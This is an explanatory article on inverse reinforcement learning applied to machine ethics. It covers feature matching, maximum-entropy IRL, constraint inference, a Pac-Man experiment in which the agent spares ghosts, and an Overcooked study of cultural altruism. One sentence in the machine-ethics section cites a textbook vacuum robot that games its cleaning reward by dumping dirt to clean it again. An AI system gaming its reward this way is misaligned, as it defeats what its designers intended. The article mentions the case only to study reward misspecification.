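# Inferring values from ethical behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning

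## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that search for a reward function that would explain a record of someone's behaviour. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes this rule, and the machine learns the behaviour that collects the largest total reward over time. Engineers have applied IRL to helicopter aerobatics, highway driving and taxi routes.

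Researchers apply inverse reinforcement learning to ethics in the hope that a machine that could work out what people care about from a record of their good behaviour might act well in situations for which nobody wrote a rule. The person or program that the machine observes is called the demonstrator.

### Describing a choice

An office worker, Ana, brings lunch every day and sits beside a colleague who sometimes has none. Reinforcement learning describes her situation as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The states are the possible situations, such as Ana having a full lunch and the colleague having nothing, or each having half. The actions are what Ana can do, here share or eat alone. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. If Ana offers half, for example, the colleague might accept nine times in ten and decline out of politeness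 the tenth. The reward function assigns a number to each state or action, perhaps a positive number when the colleague eats and a negative one when Ana is hungry all afternoon. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of the same reward now.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Ana's policy might be to share with probability 0.8 whenever her colleague has nothing. The value of a policy is the discounted total reward it brings on average. Given all five parts of the process, standard algorithms can compute the policy with the highest value.

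"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The usual reward function also depends only on these, but ethical obligations can depend on the past. Kasenberg's blog post *AI Ethics* (2017) gives the example of rent, where whether a tenant owes any today depends on whether the tenant has already paid this month. A programmer can fix this by adding "rent paid" to the state. But a machine that only observes tenants cannot determine in advance which facts about the past to add, and adding all of them makes the computation infeasible.

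### The inverse problem, and the option of just copying

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem in general terms. The learner must determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in various circumstances, measurements of what the agent could sense, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formalised the problem for Markov decision processes and described every reward function under which a given policy is optimal.

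Their condition is compact. Label the demonstrator's action in each state a₁, let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under that action and Pₐ the table under some alternative a, and let R list the reward of each state. The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state if the demonstrator carries on as before. Multiplying by P₁ − Pₐ gives the value gained, on average, by taking the demonstrator's action now instead of the alternative. The inequality requires that this gain is never negative. Many reward functions pass, including the one that is zero everywhere, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with having seen as much in 1998. Ng and Russell therefore added tie-breakers. As The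 Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer by Jordan Alexander, describes them, they prefer a reward under which the demonstrator's action beats the runner-up by a wide margin, and they prefer small rewards that are zero in most states.

A machine can also learn from demonstrations without inferring a reward function. In behavioural cloning, it learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation, which requires no model of the environment and no theory of what the demonstrator wants. The course notes *Inverse RL* list two standard weaknesses of this method. Small errors lead the machine into situations that the demonstrator never met, where the training data don't show what to do, and the machine cannot do better than the person it copies. Kasenberg adds a third weakness, which is that a robot on wheels may be unable to perform the actions of a person on legs, though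 it could still pursue the same goal.

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for inferring rewards rather than copying policies because even a slight change in how the environment responds to actions can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies and the machine can use it to compute a new policy. If Ana's colleague starts declining most offers, Ana's old habits may be a poor guide, but her reasons for sharing are the same. Kasenberg is more doubtful, because a reward function is a rule about particular states. If the machine moves from an office to a hospital ward, the states are different, even where the moral principle is the same. Both views can be right, because a reward function still applies when a familiar environment responds differently to actions, but it applies in a new environment only if someone has described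 both environments in shared terms.

### Feature matching

Those terms are features, which are measurable properties of a situation or action to which a reward can attach. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. For Ana, the features might be "colleague has eaten" and "Ana is hungry". The researcher supplies the features, so only the weights are unknown.

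Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w, makes the problem much simpler. A policy π's feature expectations, μ(π), are the discounted totals of each feature over time, averaged over many runs. The policy's value is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value, whatever the weights are. A machine that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations therefore does as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standard, even if the weights remain unknown.

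The algorithm of Abbeel and Ng gets there as follows:

1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over the demonstrations.
2. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
4. If that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
5. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 3.

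At the end, the designer can inspect the collection and choose a policy, or the machine can pick one of several at random, with set probabilities, at the start of each run. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop stops after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and that the gap in performance is at most ε if the true weights are suitably scaled. If part of the true reward lies outside the listed features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of that part. Abbeel and Ng also state that the algorithm need not recover the true reward.

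They first tested the method on a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a hidden reward. Moves failed 30% of the time. IRL came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations. A program that copied the demonstrator's action in states it had seen, and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more. This is good evidence that rewards can be learned from fewer demonstrations than policies, but the comparison favoured IRL because the 64 features it was given were the same regions that determined the reward. In ethics, much of the disagreement is about which features belong on the list.

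Their driving experiment is closer to a moral case because it looks very much like inferring character from conduct. One of the two drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, on a highway where every other car was slower. In the "nice" style the driver's priority was avoiding collisions, and in the "nasty" style it was hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced every style, as judged by eye. It gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234 for the nasty one.

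The weights learned for the fifth style match its description a little less well. This driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The learned weights gave collisions a slightly positive value (+0.009) and penalised the right lane (−0.51) nearly twice as heavily as the left (−0.28), though the description favours neither side lane. The car stayed in the middle lane, as it should, but the weights that kept it there were partly an accident of the search. Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

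### Maximum-entropy IRL

Feature matching also leaves the policy undetermined. Suppose Ana shares on 80% of the days when her colleague has no lunch. A machine could match that figure by tossing a weighted coin each day. It could also toss the coin once and, depending on the result, always share or never share. Both policies have the same expected rate of sharing, but the second has a 20% chance of producing a machine that never shares.

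Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle the choice with the maximum-entropy principle from statistics. Among the probability distributions over courses of action that match the demonstrator's feature counts, they choose the one with the highest entropy. This distribution is the most spread out, so it adds no preference that the counts do not require. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also defends the principle on the grounds that, if an adversary may pick the true distribution from those that fit the data, the maximum-entropy choice minimises the expected prediction error, measured as log loss.

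In an environment without chance the principle leads to a definite formula. The probability of a path (a whole course of action) is

P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where f holds the feature counts along the path, θ the reward weights, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. A demonstrator who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist whose formula for the energies of gas molecules has the same shape. Such a person usually does the better thing and sometimes does not, and mistakes become rarer as they become more costly.

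Fitting the weights is a loop:

1. Guess the weights. Zero for all of them will do.
2. Compute the policy that the weights imply. The algorithm works backwards from the end states, adding up the exponentiated rewards of everything that could follow each action, and an action's share of the sum is its probability.
3. Run the policy forwards from the starting state to find how often, on average, it visits each state, and from the visit counts work out the feature counts.
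4. Subtract these from the demonstrator's feature counts. Where the demonstrator has more of a feature than the model does, raise its weight; where the demonstrator has less, lower it. Return to step 2 until the difference vanishes.

Ana's reward function can be worked out by hand. She has one choice, to share or not, and since only the difference between the rewards affects behaviour, the reward for not sharing can be set to 0. Call the reward for sharing r. The Boltzmann-rational probability of sharing is eʳ / (eʳ + 1). Setting this equal to 0.8 gives eʳ = 4, so r = ln 4, or about 1.39. The loop converges to the same value. With r = 0, the model shares half the time, which is 0.3 too little. If each correction is four times the gap, r becomes 1.2 and the model shares 77% of the time. The next round gives r = 1.33 and 79%, and later corrections are smaller still. The inferred reward would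 be 0 for someone who shared on half the days and ln 19, or about 2.94, for someone who shared on 95% of them, but no finite reward would fit someone who always shared.

Ana eats alone on 20% of days, and the choice rule allows two explanations for this. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the rule from both. In the explanation used by machine-learning researchers, the person gains something from varying their choices and so randomises. In the one economists use for decisions such as job choice, the person always picks the best option, but each option's appeal includes a private shock that day which the observer cannot see. Ana may have slept badly, for example, or the soup may have been unusually good. Kang proves that, with matching conventions for the size of the shocks, the two explanations predict identical data. The figure of 1.39 therefore summarises how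 Ana tends to choose but does not show whether she eats alone at random or for a reason.

When one choice leads to others, the model must also define what counts as an option. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes between two places, where two of the routes share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. Earlier methods applied the Boltzmann rule separately at each junction and scored each turn by the best route that follows it. They therefore gave a probability of one half to the route that shares no road and one quarter to each of the others. Kang's version of the rule also works junction by junction, but it scores each turn by all the routes that follow it, so in this example each route again gets one third.

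Chance complicates the inference. If the colleague may decline Ana's offer, some of the variety among paths comes from the colleague and is not evidence about Ana. Ziebart and colleagues handled this in 2008 with an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. Whenever outcomes are random, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recommends a later version of the method, which counts only the entropy of the person's choices, each conditioned on what the person could know at the time.

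Ziebart and colleagues first tested their method on satellite-positioning data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The data covered twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles of driving, on a road map with over 300,000 segments. They described each route by 22 feature counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starts and destinations. The model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.7% for the best earlier IRL method and 72.4% for a rule that always picked the fastest route. The gains over earlier methods were statistically significant but modest.

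The neural-network version does not assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, so nobody has to guess the right formula for combining them. A network takes in a description of each state and outputs its reward, and it is trained on the difference between how often the demonstrator and the model visit each state. The Gradient cites work by Wulfmeier and colleagues, who used convolutional networks in this way, and by Finn, Levine and Abbeel in robotics. However, the output is no longer a short list of named weights, which makes it harder for a person to check what the machine has learned. Two later variants are cooperative IRL, in which the human knows the reward and helps the machine learn it, and adversarial IRL, which replaces the comparison of visit counts with a trained classifier.

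### Learning from comparisons

People can often judge conduct that they could not or would not perform, and their judgements are data too. The standard way to turn them into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It takes pairwise preferences, judgements that one of two courses of action is better than the other, and sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

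This is the Boltzmann rule with two options. Suppose 100 people read two accounts of the same lunch hour, and 80 judge the one in which Ana shares to be better than the one in which she does not. The fitted gap in reward is again ln 4.

The arithmetic is the same, but the number now measures how far the panel of judges leans towards sharing, which need not match how often any of them would share. The number can be the same for 100 judges who each lean towards sharing with some doubt as for 80 who are certain of it and 20 who are certain of the opposite. Choices and judgements may therefore disagree, and a method that uses both has more information. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches for this purpose.

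### Copying, predicting and recovering values

An IRL experiment can succeed in three ways, and researchers who report success do not always specify which one they mean. The machine may copy Ana's behaviour, so that when placed in her office it shares about as often as she does. It may predict her behaviour in situations outside the record, such as a week when she has less food than usual. Or it may recover the values that produced her behaviour, so that the reward function it learns rewards what she cares about.

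Two different reward functions could explain Ana's behaviour. She might gain 1.39 when her colleague gets to eat, or gain 1.39 when people see her being generous. In an open office these events always occur together, so both rewards fit her behaviour perfectly and both produce a machine that shares 80% of the time. The rewards make different predictions if Ana can leave half her lunch in the fridge for the colleague anonymously. The reward for a fed colleague still predicts that she shares 80% of the time, while the reward for being seen predicts 50%, because sharing and not sharing are worth the same when nobody is watching. Copying her office behaviour perfectly gives the learner no evidence about which prediction is right. Correctly predicting her behaviour in new situations wouldn't distinguish the rewards either if all those situations also had an audience.

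A machine that has the right values, and a correct model of how the person chooses and how the world responds, will predict the person's behaviour well and can copy it when needed. This inference is safer than concluding from good predictions that a machine has the right values.

Copying, prediction and recovery each need a different test. To test copying, a researcher only has to compare the learner with the demonstrator in the same environment, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is about this comparison. To test prediction, the researcher needs situations that the learner has not seen. The taxi study passed a mild form of this test, since the withheld trips were in the same city and on the same roads. To test recovery, the researcher must know the demonstrator's values from some other source, which is easy when the demonstrator is a program whose reward the researcher wrote, but hard when it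 is a person. The taxi study inferred weights for each type of road and turn, but nobody had an independent record of the drivers' preferences to check them against.

### Why machine ethics took up the method

Machine ethics studies how autonomous systems can come to behave ethically. The field is interested in IRL mostly because writing a reward function by hand is difficult. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but could not write down a reward function for driving well, with a weight for every consideration from pedestrians to lane changes. Mistakes in a reward function can also lead to perverse behaviour. In a textbook example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, a vacuum robot rewarded for each act of cleaning learns to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Moral and social norms are more numerous than the rules of driving and depend more on context. Kasenberg writes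 that IRL offers a way to teach good behaviour without writing down every norm or endlessly retuning a reward.

He also cautions that people do not always do what is right. A machine that learned from everyone would learn ordinary conduct, including lapses. Someone has to choose demonstrators whose conduct is worth learning from, and the algorithm does not make that ethical judgement.

Only a handful of studies seem to have tried this. A 2024 systematic review of reinforcement learning in machine ethics by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik found that the number of papers rose steadily after 2020 and peaked in 2023. The review groups 34 papers by the example each one works through. It also groups papers by whose ethics the machine is supposed to learn. Only three fall under a human expert or demonstrator, and two more under a cooperative human. These categories do not single out IRL, so the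 counts are only a rough gauge of its use.

The studies are also hard to compare. The reviewers found few test problems that appeared in more than one paper; one was a vegan version of Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts counts as wrong. Most researchers compared their ethical agent with one that had no ethics at all, which is a weak baseline, and hardly any compared two ethical methods. In several papers, the reviewers struggled to see what made the example ethical. In one, for instance, a robot chef learned to cook the meals its owner liked.

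## Learning a prohibition from demonstrations in Pac-Man

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, trained a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, although the game awards points for eating them. They did not tell the program about the prohibition, so it had to infer it from recorded games in which the player did not eat ghosts.

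Pac-Man moves through a maze eating dots while ghosts chase him. Each dot earns 10 points, clearing the maze earns 500, and each step loses one point. Colliding with a ghost loses the game and 500 points. Eating either of two special dots makes the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames, during which Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. An eaten ghost goes back to its box and soon resumes the chase. In the maze the researchers used, the maximum score was 2,170, or 1,370 without eating any ghosts. An ordinary reinforcement learner trained on the score alone averaged 1,675.86 over 100 games.

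### The demonstrator and the learned reward

The demonstrator was also a program. Noothigattu and colleagues trained it on the game's own rewards plus a penalty of 1,000 for every ghost eaten, then made it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. They write that human demonstrations would have been better, but that they used a program for simplicity. Using a program also means that the demonstrator's true reward is known.

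They inferred the weights by applying Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching method to 100 recorded games. They chose four features: dots eaten, game won, ghosts eaten and game lost. Apart from the one-point penalty for each step, these are the events that determine the score. As a check, they also ran the method on 100 games by the points-only player. The table shows both results, with each column rescaled so that a loss has a weight of −500, because only the ratios between weights affect behaviour.

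| Event | Game's reward | Learned from the score-seeking player | Ghost-sparing demonstrator's reward | Learned from the ghost-sparing demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +1.3 | +10 | +6.1 |
| Winning | +500 | +73 | +500 | +118 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | +149 | −800 | −2,071 |
| Losing | −500 | −500 | −500 | −500 |

The learned rewards all have the correct sign, including the large negative value for ghosts that the researchers hoped for, but their proportions are much less accurate. In the check, the method made a ghost worth twice as much as a win, when in the game it is worth less than half as much. Noothigattu and colleagues say that result leads to almost the same best policy as the true reward. That may well be true, but it is a claim about behaviour rather than the reward values. In the main run, the demonstrator's reward made eating a ghost 1.6 times as bad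 as losing, and the learned reward made it about four times as bad. These errors may be partly due to overlap between events. Every win comes with exactly 97 eaten dots, so the records contain little information about how to divide the credit between winning and eating dots.

The researchers then trained a new policy on the learned reward. This constraint policy ate an average of 0.03 ghosts and scored an average of 1,268.52 points per game. It successfully copied the demonstrated behaviour, but the experiment is a weak test of prediction because every game took place in the same maze.

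### Choosing between two policies

The program now had a constraint policy and a score policy (the ordinary learner described above). Noothigattu and colleagues give several reasons for not using the constraint policy all the time. People may be good at showing what not to do but poor at collecting points. Demonstrations may also be dangerous or expensive to collect in some parts of the environment. Finally, a program that mixes the two policies might find better combinations than any demonstrator did.

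The part that does the mixing is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of a few options after observing something about the situation. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".) At each step of the game it does the following:

1. It reads the context. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), a longer account of the same experiment, gives this as a constant and the distance to the nearest scared ghost.
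2. For each policy, it draws at random one plausible estimate of how well that policy pays in this context. The less experience it has of a policy, the more widely the draws vary, so a neglected policy still gets an occasional trial.
3. It lets the policy with the higher draw make the move.
4. It computes the payoff and updates its estimates.

The payoff is

λ [r_C + γV_C(s′)] + (1 − λ) [r_R + γV_R(s′)]

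where r_C is the learned reward for the move, r_R is the game's reward, and V_C(s′) and V_R(s′) are the totals that the constraint policy and the score policy would expect to collect from the next state, s′. The designer sets λ, which fixes how much the prohibition counts against the score.

With λ = 0 the program always uses the score policy, which averages 1,675.86 points and eats many ghosts. With λ = 1 it always uses the constraint policy, which averages 1,268.52 points and 0.03 ghosts. For values in between, the researchers trained the bandit for 100 games at each setting and tested it on 100 more. The program's behaviour changed abruptly. Up to λ = 0.215 it ate as many ghosts as it could, and above 0.22 it ate almost none.

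A rough calculation shows why there is a threshold. Before training the bandit, the researchers rescaled the learned weights to about the same size as the game's, which made the learned reward for eating a ghost about −930. The combined reward for eating one is then 200(1 − λ) − 930λ, which turns negative at about λ = 0.18. The bandit also counts later rewards, so the jump may not fall exactly there. But its position depends on the learned size of the penalty, which IRL got wrong, so a designer could not take λ = 0.2 to mean that the prohibition counts for a fifth.

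At moderate settings above the threshold, the bandit used the score policy while no ghost was scared and switched to the constraint policy as soon as one was. This is sensible, since Pac-Man can only break the rule while a ghost is scared. Noothigattu and colleagues value this arrangement because an observer can always tell which policy is in control, which would not be possible if they had trained a single policy on the sum of the two rewards. However, the only information they gave the bandit about the game was the feature that shows when a violation is possible. Mixing the policies also could not raise the score much here, because the constraint policy already came within about 100 points of the maximum possible without eating ghosts.

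In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, the philosopher Aleks Knoks and the computer scientist Marija Slavkovik (2026) argue that calling an action morally right requires a moral standard separate from the agent's other goals. The reward behind the constraint policy mixes points for eating dots and winning with a penalty for eating ghosts, so it represents neither morality nor the game, and they conclude that it gives no principled basis for calling the behaviour moral. Their objection seems correct about this reward function, but it has less force against methods that keep the task and the prohibition separate.

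### Learning only the penalty

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner already knows the task reward and must infer what the demonstrator treats as off limits. They build on maximum-entropy IRL, in which a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward. Suppose Ana can walk to the office by three equally short routes, one of which crosses a flower bed. If only the length of the walk matters, each route has a probability of one third. On all ten recorded mornings, she avoids the flower bed. Forbidding the route across it raises the probability of each of the others to one half, which makes her record about 58 times more probable. The best constraint rules out as much of the total probability as possible without ruling out anything the demonstrator did.

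Without a limit, this reasoning would imply that everything Ana happened not to do is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, on a single place, action or feature, and stop when the next one barely improves the match between predicted and observed behaviour. They prove that this step-by-step search rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same number of constraints.

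Their first test was a 9-by-9 grid in which a simulated traveller crosses from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 demonstrations, the method found constraints on a feature, an action and several squares. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody with that destination would want to make the move. In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor. The researchers first learned an ordinary walking reward from people crossing the empty floor, then looked for constraints in the paths around the obstacle. They detected the obstacle but missed some of its squares, and they also marked three empty squares.

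Behaviour therefore doesn't reveal a prohibition that nobody is tempted to break. The method also fails to learn a constraint if even one demonstration violates it. If the player accidentally ate one ghost in one of 100 games, the method would not learn that eating ghosts is forbidden.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, replace bans with penalties, so a demonstrator may occasionally accept a penalty. Two of the team, Nicholas Mattei and Francesca Rossi, had also worked on the Pac-Man experiment. The team criticises that experiment's design because nobody can extract the prohibition from it and use it elsewhere. Their own reward is the known task reward minus a learned penalty, a weighted sum of features. The algorithm raises the penalty on a feature whenever the model predicts more of it than the demonstrators show.

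They tested this on the same kind of grid, with a reward of −4 for each straight move, 10 for reaching the goal and −50 for each violation. In most of the tests, one move in ten failed and went in a random direction. On Scobee and Sastry's original problem, with hard bans and no randomness, the new method did about as well as theirs. On random grids with soft penalties, using ten sets of 100 demonstrations, it almost never inferred a constraint that didn't exist. The scoring was somewhat forgiving, because a false constraint only counted as an error if its estimated probability exceeded the true figure by a margin, and the best results used a margin of 0.2. They did not count missed constraints, reasoning that demonstrations contain no information about squares that no sensible path goes near. That is a fair reason, but it means the results can't show how many of the true constraints the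 method finds.

The most interesting test for ethics is whether learned penalties transfer to new grids. Glazier and colleagues learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid, then moved the start, the goal, the coloured squares and the forbidden squares. On 50 new grids, a learner that began with the old penalties and received 50 new demonstrations earned more reward, and matched the demonstrators more closely, than one that started from scratch. A penalty on blue squares can carry over because both grids have blue squares. However, the first learner had twice as many demonstrations in total, and avoiding coloured squares is only loosely an ethical matter.

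These experiments are small and now fairly old. The line of work that grew from Scobee and Sastry is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, and its recent papers mostly concern control and safety. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, train policies that respect several kinds of demonstrated constraint at once. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still assumes the task reward is known, and finds the constraint by training a classifier to distinguish states the learner visits from states the expert visits. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) drops the assumption of a known reward. It sorts demonstrators into groups with similar preferences and infers the constraints that all the groups share. This change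 is useful for ethics because people who want different things may still observe the same prohibition.

### Penalising departures from ordinary conduct

All these methods need demonstrations of the task by people who do it ethically. Wu and Lin (2017) wanted to avoid this requirement in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Recording people walking around a shopping district is cheaper than recording many people shopping ethically for exactly the items on a robot's list. If most human conduct is ethical, whatever people are trying to achieve, then the robot can learn what to avoid from the cheaper recordings.

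Ethics shaping adjusts a reward that the programmer has written, rather than inferring one from behaviour. It counts how often people take each action in each state. If people almost never take an action and the machine is more likely to take it than they are, the machine receives a penalty. If people nearly always take an action and the machine is less likely to take it, the machine receives a bonus. In all other cases the reward stays the same. The penalty and the bonus grow with the distance between the machine's policy and the human one. The designer sets the thresholds for "almost never" and "nearly always".

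Wu and Lin tried this on three tasks:

- **Fetching milk.** A robot crosses a 10-by-10 room containing 16 babies, five of them crying. The programmer's reward is 20 for reaching the milk and −1 per step, so all 48,620 of the shortest routes are equally good, including those that run over babies. With shaping, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones. It comforted more of them than the simulated humans did.
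- **Avoiding injured cats.** A car on a busy road loses 20 points for a collision and gains 0.5 for driving straight. Shaping greatly reduced the number of cats it hit, with no significant difference in collisions.
- **Rescuing elderly people.** The car picks up people with dementia who are stranded in traffic. It rescued many more with shaping, and its driving score fell slightly.

The "human" data in all three experiments came from programs that followed ethical rules written by Wu and Lin. In the milk task, for example, simulated people walked at random but avoided quiet babies and went to adjacent crying ones with probability 0.95. In the cat task, the rule put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding collisions with other cars. That ranking is ethically contestable, even though Wu and Lin say the cats stand in for injured people. The experiments show that the machine can learn regularities from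 behaviour that has no particular goal. They don't support the assumption that makes the method attractive, that typical conduct is ethical, because the simulated people were programmed to act ethically.

Glazier and colleagues add that a method based on raw counts will probably find many constraints that are not real. People may avoid an action because it is wrong, pointless or tiring, and the counts look the same in each case. A known task reward helps by showing which avoided actions would have benefited the demonstrator.

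### What a penalty leaves out

In every one of these experiments, the researchers knew the forbidden act before the learning began. Noothigattu and colleagues included "number of ghosts eaten" among four features, so the algorithm only had to find the sign and size of its weight. A designer who knows that much could also write the rule down directly. The thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) does this, training agents to comply with norms written in symbolic form. Learning from demonstrations would be most useful for norms that nobody has thought to list, but nobody would have supplied features for those norms either. Noothigattu and colleagues suggested using neural networks to learn constraints without hand-made features, but did not try this on the rule against eating ghosts.

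A penalty also does not include the reason for a prohibition. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its method with an expert who takes a longer route to a goal because there is a lion on the shorter bridge. A learner that knows the task reward but not about the lion can infer from the detour that it should keep off the bridge, but it would still keep off after the lion had gone.

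A player might spare the ghosts because being eaten hurts them, or because tournament rules forbid it. Both reasons lead to the same moves in the recorded games. Concern about pain would also rule out trapping a ghost in a corner and tormenting it, which the tournament rules might allow. The learned reward has a weight for ghosts eaten but none for ghosts tormented, so it doesn't penalise tormenting them, whichever reason the demonstrator had.

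## Learning altruism from people playing a cooking game

In the Pac-Man experiment, the demonstrator was a program whose reward the researchers had written. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used 300 people as demonstrators instead. They wanted to know whether a machine could learn how altruistic a group is by observing its members, as a child might, and then apply what it had learned in an unfamiliar situation. They define altruism as helping someone else in a way that leaves the helper worse off.

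Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist on the team, had studied sharing in small children. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Joseph, 2025), an article published by the University of Washington, reports that Meltzoff and a colleague found signs of altruism at 19 months, and unusually generous sharing among children raised in Latino American culture. The team therefore recruited 190 US adults who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, and expected the Latino group to share more.

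### The game and how people played it

The researchers adapted Overcooked, a commercial video game in which chefs prepare meals within a time limit. Their version has two kitchens side by side, with one chef in each. To make a soup, a chef carries three onions from a store to a pot, collects the soup in a bowl and delivers it for 10 points. Each chef has a separate score, and a round lasts 60 seconds. The chef on the right has to walk much further for onions. The chef on the left can help by leaving an onion on a square between the kitchens, called the cooperation bridge, but this takes time away from making soup.

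Participants did not know that the other chef was a program. In rounds 1 and 3 they played on the left, and the program on the right called for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed. In round 2 they switched sides, and the program left onions on the bridge for a randomly chosen half of the participants but never for the other half.

In round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but sharing varied far more within the groups than between them, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21 respectively. An earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), noted that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing, so a participant's group was a poor guide to whether they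 shared.

Receiving help in round 2 roughly doubled how much people shared in round 3. People who received no help shared about as much as before, even though they too had just spent a round in the worse kitchen. By round 3, the difference between Latino and White participants was no longer statistically significant. One minute with a helpful partner changed people's behaviour, so the first-round figures may reflect how people treat a stranger who has not yet helped them rather than a fixed level of generosity.

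### From carried onions to a reward function

The team trained its agents on round 1 only. They cut the recordings into 2,958 traces, each starting when a participant picks up an onion and ending when they put it in the pot or on the bridge. 476 traces (16%) end at the bridge. They made four sets of training data: the Latino participants' traces, the White participants' traces, all traces that end at the bridge, and all that end at the pot. The last two produce a fully altruistic agent and a selfish one for comparison.

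These counts are hard to reconcile with the averages for each group. The 2,482 onions that went into pots would make at most 827 soups, which implies about 0.58 shared onions per soup overall, far more than either group's average. Both could be right if the averages leave out people who shared onions but never delivered a soup, though Oliveira and colleagues do not mention doing this.

The reward function takes 18 numbers that describe the state of the game. Six give the agent's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove. Four give the direction it is facing, and four record whether it is carrying an onion along the shortest path to the stove. The other four are yes-or-no features for whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the agent has an onion, and whether the other agent has one. The researchers chose these features by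 hand and adjusted them based on the training results.

They fitted the reward with the neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train a policy on each successive version of the reward. They judged each learned reward by how closely the policy copied the participants' movements.

To measure how altruistic a learned reward is, they defined a sharing ratio:

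sharing ratio = (average reward per step on trips to the bridge) / (average reward per step on trips to the pot)

The researchers took the trips from the human recordings, rescaled the rewards, and divided the average reward for steps towards the bridge by the average for steps towards the pot. The selfish agent had the lowest ratio, followed by the agent trained on White participants, the agent trained on Latino participants and the fully altruistic agent. Even the selfish agent's ratio was above zero, because some things, such as carrying an onion, earn reward on both kinds of trip.

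The sharing ratio describes the learned reward, not how many onions an agent gives away. According to a December 2025 press release from the University of Washington, the agent trained on Latino data gave away more onions, but Oliveira and colleagues do not report a rate of sharing for either agent in the paper. They report the ratios and one sample trip for each agent, in which the Latino-trained agent takes its onion to the bridge and the White-trained agent takes its onion to the pot. They also trained only one reward function on each set of data, so readers cannot tell how much the ratios would vary if the training were repeated. The four ratios fall in the order expected if the method worked, but this is only indirect evidence that the agents copied each group's rate of sharing.

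### Why the participants might have shared

Both groups' agents learned rewards that placed a high value on onions in the pot. The Latino-trained agent placed a higher value than the White-trained agent on an onion on the bridge and on the other chef holding an onion. Oliveira and colleagues interpret this as a difference in altruism. They list as a limitation that they did not ask participants what they believed or intended, and several other motives would lead to the same trips to the bridge.

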